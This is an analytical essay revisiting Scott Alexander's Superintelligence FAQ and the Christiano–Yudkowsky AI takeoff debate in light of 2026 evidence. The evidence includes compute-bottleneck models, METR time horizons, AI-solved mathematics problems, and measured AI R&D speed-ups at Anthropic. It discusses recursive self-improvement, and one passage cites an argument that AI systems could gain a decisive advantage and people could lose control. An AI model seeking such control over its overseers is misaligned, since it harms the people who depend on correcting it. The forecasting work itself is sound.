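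This overhang is more plausible than the one in the FAQ, since nobody has to leave a supercomputer idle until the right program is written. But weaker AIs would have had the same overhang, with millions of copies of their own. A hundred million copies also have to divide up the work, whereas Alexander's single AI thinks faster. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how this could slow an intelligence explosion, or prevent it if the work is hard enough to split.

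In his review, Alexander apologises for calling this kind of takeoff "slow", and he wants AI companies to decide in advance when they would stop and reassess safety. His advice hadn't changed much, because the FAQ had already recommended early planning for a takeoff this short, but he no longer assumed that a gradual takeoff would be long.

The model can't show that takeoff will be gradual, because Davidson assumes that AI capabilities improve continuously with research effort. He admits that a new technique could improve them much faster, and considers the evolution of humans weak evidence for this. His own estimates therefore span a wider range than the model's. He gives a 10% chance that takeoff will last less than about four months and a 10% chance that it will last more than twenty years.

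### Running out of computers

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and this may limit how much a hundred million extra researchers can achieve. Economists use a formula for production with two inputs, which here are computing power K and research labour L:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, and the halves give the two inputs equal weight. ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, a shortage of either input limits output. Davidson used ρ = −0.5 in his 2023 model, though with different weights.

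If K, L and Y all start at 1 and K stays fixed, having a hundred times as many researchers lowers L^ρ to 0.1 and the bracket to 0.55, so output rises to only 3.3. With unlimited researchers, the bracket falls to ½ and output reaches its maximum of 4. Under such a ceiling, Alexander's loop can't accelerate indefinitely. Once research is four times as fast, the gap between breakthroughs stops shrinking at 2.3 days, and if discoveries are getting harder, it starts to grow again.

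The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) puts it at 6 times today's pace if ρ is −0.4, a value based on American manufacturing, and at 32 times if ρ is −0.2. If ρ is zero, there is no ceiling. Davidson, who also wrote this analysis, now thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The manufacturing estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by only about a factor of two, and they don't cover workers becoming more intelligent. More efficient algorithms also let the same computers run more experiments. Even so, he gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold within a year.

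Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the bottleneck directly. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between staff and computing power from 2014 to 2024, as computing power became cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which must be above 1 for a software-only explosion unless new ideas actually get easier to find. (A ρ of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.67.)

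Whitfill and Wu's first model gives 2.58, which means that researchers can easily make up for scarce computing power. Their second model uses the same 27 observations but counts only experiments close in size to the largest models, and it gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

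In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual increase in productivity per point since coding agents appeared is 9% and rising, which would mean that AI is speeding up its own development, but not yet enough to sustain the acceleration.

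The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Alexander, also came to expect less of a speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated. Largely for this reason, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. This result is mixed for Christiano because it delays the takeoff, but if mediocre AI helps less than expected, the change when full automation arrives could be more abrupt.

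In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research, but expects friction in the self-improvement loop to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test, while the best researchers have to make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Adding agents also helps less and less. One person can find work for three or four, and some can manage thirty or forty, but few could think of three hundred useful tasks a day. Similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and people still have to decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computers.

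Lambert illustrates the problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If people must do a tenth of the work, even infinitely fast agents can speed up the work at most tenfold. If people must do only a hundredth, the limit is a hundredfold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better AI both does more research with each unit of computing power and shrinks the human share of the work, so the limit keeps rising. Lambert's argument is therefore strongest for the next few years, while people still supervise the agents and choose their tasks. It would be much weaker if AI learned to do those jobs too, though the agents would still have to share the computers.

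## What AI systems have shown since 2016

A computer that matched a rat in 2020 would have 22 points in 2026 on the first ladder in *Superintelligence FAQ* and 42 on the second. Both scores fall between a rat and a chimp. In the moderate scenario, AIs make only "academically interesting gains" on specific problems for decades, and none resembles even a young child until 2047.

AI has advanced much faster than all of these dates implied. Alexander expected AIs in 2020 to be good at a few simple games and to lack common sense, and he was partly right. But GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released that year, could already write passable essays. On 20 November 2026, an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, as the LessWrong user djbinder reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*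 (2026).

Alexander offered the dates as illustrations, so missing them shouldn't count much against him. A worse problem is that the AI of 2026 doesn't fit on any one rung of the ladders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI can be far better than most humans in one field and worse in another, takeoff happens at different times in different fields.

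AI has moved through the human range quickly in mathematics. A few years ago, djbinder recalls, people mocked the leading models because they couldn't reliably multiply. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, level with the best school students in the world. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sixteen months later. Chess programs took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov, so mathematics is much better evidence for a narrow human range than anything Alexander had in 2016. But mathematics is also unusually well suited to current training methods, because a computer can check many of the answers. METR's results on evaluation design and philosophy give no sign that AI is moving through the human range as quickly in those areas.

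### The fastest computer of 2026

Alexander expected the top supercomputer of 2026 to be a hundred times faster than that of 2016. The 2016 leader, TaihuLight, scored 93 petaflops on the standard benchmark, as Feldman reported in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* (2016), so a hundredfold increase would be 9,300 petaflops. The leader in November 2026, LineShine, scores 2,198 petaflops, about 24 times as much as TaihuLight, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). At that speed, Alexander's imaginary Einstein program would make a breakthrough every nine hours instead of every two.

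But the ranking has become a poor guide to the computing power available for AI. Only 27 of the 500 machines on the November list were new, the fewest in its history. Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, links this to AI data centres, which are taking up the new hardware. The main benchmark also requires more precise arithmetic than AI training does. On a less precise test, LineShine reached 7,920 petaflops in June but came only fourth, according to TOP500, which compiles the list. A plausible figure for training Anthropic's largest model of 2026 is 10²⁷ calculations, which would take LineShine four years at that speed.

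Nobody today could move a leading model to a far larger computer, as in the FAQ's transfer story, because companies already train these models on some of the largest clusters in existence, and no government has a machine two hundred times bigger. Christiano's reply to the overhang argument has held up well here, since developers saw that more computing power made AI better and bought as much as they could from the start.

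### Measures of pace

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long tasks take a human expert. METR predicts that a model with a 50% horizon of one hour will succeed at half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. Most of the tasks involve software. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

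Growth used to be slower, with horizons doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the five hours of a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra decided that her forecast was much too conservative. METR had so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval for its Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure is close to Cotra's original forecast, though METR has since changed the tasks.

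Even a perfectly regular curve could be misleading, because equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR's chart is thus a better guide to the pace of progress than to what a given model can do.

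The gap between tests and ordinary work may be much bigger than that. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with OpenAI and Google data on internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds the gap is growing. If so, some of the apparent speed of AI progress comes from testing on tidy tasks.

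The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so it depends less on any single set of tasks. Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration on several measures, including the index, at about the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check than mathematics and programming. Progress has sped up on both METR's chart and Epoch's index, but neither shows anything like the FAQ's leap from below a smart adult to far beyond Einstein in a year.

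### Abrupt results in mathematics

In early December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that between 1992 and 2025, and never more than four in a single year.

Many results came in large batches. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 at once, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) calls this perhaps the biggest day in the history of mathematics. OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions in special cases. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was only 9%. But each result took around three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000, so a company can attempt thousands of problems and publish the successes together.

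METR's horizon would have grown only about threefold in those six months. An open problem is one that the best mathematicians have already tried and failed to solve, so an AI can improve for years without solving any. Once it becomes slightly better than they are at some kind of proof, it may solve many of them at around the same time. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point that steady progress can have abrupt effects, and mathematics is now a stronger example than his nuclear pile because it concerns AI itself.

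Christiano can also claim some support, because a slightly worse AI did come first, and anyone who watched the Olympiad in 2025 had more than a year's warning. However, the 2025 models had much less effect on open problems than their successors, and this is the part of his argument Yudkowsky attacked. Christiano's best answer is that he was writing about economic and military power. Although half a proof doesn't settle a conjecture, a company can make money from an AI that does half a job.

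In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded his probability that an AI would be capable of gold at the Olympiad by 2025 as under 8%, and Yudkowsky's as over 16%. Yudkowsky did better, but both had thought it unlikely. If the probabilities were exactly 8% and 16%, the outcome was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, which is modest evidence for him. It is weaker evidence about takeoff, because progress was fairly gradual, with Google DeepMind's systems coming within a point of gold in 2024. Christiano had expected progress to be slower. Alexander wrote in 2022 that he couldn't quite see how the forecast connected to the rest of the debate, but that a gold medal should move people a little towards Yudkowsky.

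### AI that speeds up AI research

The FAQ's fastest scenario depends on AI improving AI, and by 2026 companies had begun to publish figures on this. The Anthropic Institute, part of the company that makes Claude, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the company's staff were producing much more code. Thomas Kwa of METR has explained why research need not speed up as much as code output.

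Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and half on everything else, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project that took 100 hours now takes 55, so the researcher finishes 1.8 times as many. Even if coding were instant, the researcher could finish only twice as many. If code output rises far more than this, people may be writing code for less valuable purposes. One reader of Kwa's post said his team could test many more product ideas but found good ones about as often. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his assumptions.

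Asking researchers how much faster they work doesn't help much either. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, partly because the sample was small and partly because METR's own research had shown that people are bad at judging how much faster they work.

METR then tried to measure the overall effect. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that on well-specified tasks the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up, with a 95% confidence interval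 of 1.5 to 2.8.

That estimate is fragile. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which would put AI's contribution well short of a doubling. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

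A single large improvement could also look like a faster trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and thought they fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores could reasonably be read as a jump alone when only public models were included, but not once Anthropic's internal models are added. On either account, progress has been faster since the jump than before it.

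Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it, and an AI that makes research somewhat less than twice as fast fits that description well. But this stage could be short. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz says that a "naive extrapolation" puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial speed-up. If the first stage surprised the people who watch for it, a gradual takeoff may give less useful warning than Christiano hoped.

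### The economic test

World output has not doubled in four years, and the statistics show no sign that it is about to. At 3% a year, it grows by about 13% in four years. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Christiano's test therefore has no result yet. If output first doubled within a single year starting now, the takeoff would count as fast.

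AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than the economy. Benjamin Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Their revenue is still tiny compared with world output, and it can't keep growing eightfold a year for long.

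Take the earlier example in which AI output triples every year, but hold human output fixed at one unit. In the four years before the first one-year doubling, total output grows from 1.012 to 2, or 1.98-fold. This perfectly smooth takeoff just misses a four-year doubling and counts as fast. If human output grows 3% a year, it passes. With faster AI growth, it fails either way:

| Yearly growth in AI output | Growth in total output over the four years before the first one-year doubling, human output fixed | The same, human output growing 3% a year |
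|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.98-fold | 2.19-fold |
| 4.7-fold | 1.37-fold | 1.53-fold |
| 8-fold | 1.17-fold | 1.31-fold |

In the last row, AI output grows at the same rate every year, with no breakthrough, yet economic growth barely speeds up before the economy starts doubling annually. A fast takeoff by Christiano's test is therefore weak evidence of the sudden technical leap that Yudkowsky expected. It would still leave anyone relying on economic growth as an alarm with little warning.

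In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected to using economic growth as the warning sign. He argued that people could lose control of the future before growth speeds up at all, for example if AI systems gained a decisive advantage before businesses used them widely. He also thought that growth was a poor proxy for the things that make a slow takeoff safer, such as warning accidents and public awareness of the risk. The events of 2026 support at least part of his argument, since AI has transformed mathematics and measurably sped up AI research while economic output has hardly moved.

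### Alexander's forecasts in 2026

Alexander gives probabilities for his own views in *My AI Opinions*, published on 11 June 2026. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the time from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, giving a 25% chance that it will be less than one year, 50% less than four years and 75% less than ten.

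Alexander's median forecast is a moderate takeoff in the FAQ's sense, though he now measures takeoff from roughly human level. If it is measured from GPT-3 in 2020 to a few years after 2034, it would take nearly two decades, which is close to what he used to call slow.

Alexander's main argument is the one he made about Go ten years earlier. In many fields AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and he thinks the gap between expert and genius is smaller. He adds that chess and Go programs took only a few years to get from beating professionals to beating everyone. This is true of Go, but chess took longer. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, nine years before its successor Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Alexander also says the step from expert to genius might be slow, because there is less training data from the top of the human range and because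 an AI can beat experts in some contests while remaining incompetent in other ways.

He expects AI to improve faster than it spreads through the economy. His median estimate is that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs ten years after AGI arrives, so he thinks superhuman AI will probably come before human-level AI has finished spreading. This doesn't commit him to a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, because output could still double before AI does half of those jobs. But it moves him away from Christiano's picture, in which weaker AI has already transformed the world by the time the strongest arrives.

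The FAQ's most dramatic calculation was about AI self-improvement. Alexander now says he doesn't know how fast self-improvement will go and doubts that anyone else does. Progress depends on some combination of research talent and computing power, and nobody has seen what happens when talent becomes far more plentiful than computing power. He thinks self-improvement could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". He rates the AI Futures Project's models among the best, but thinks even that group has little confidence in its answer.
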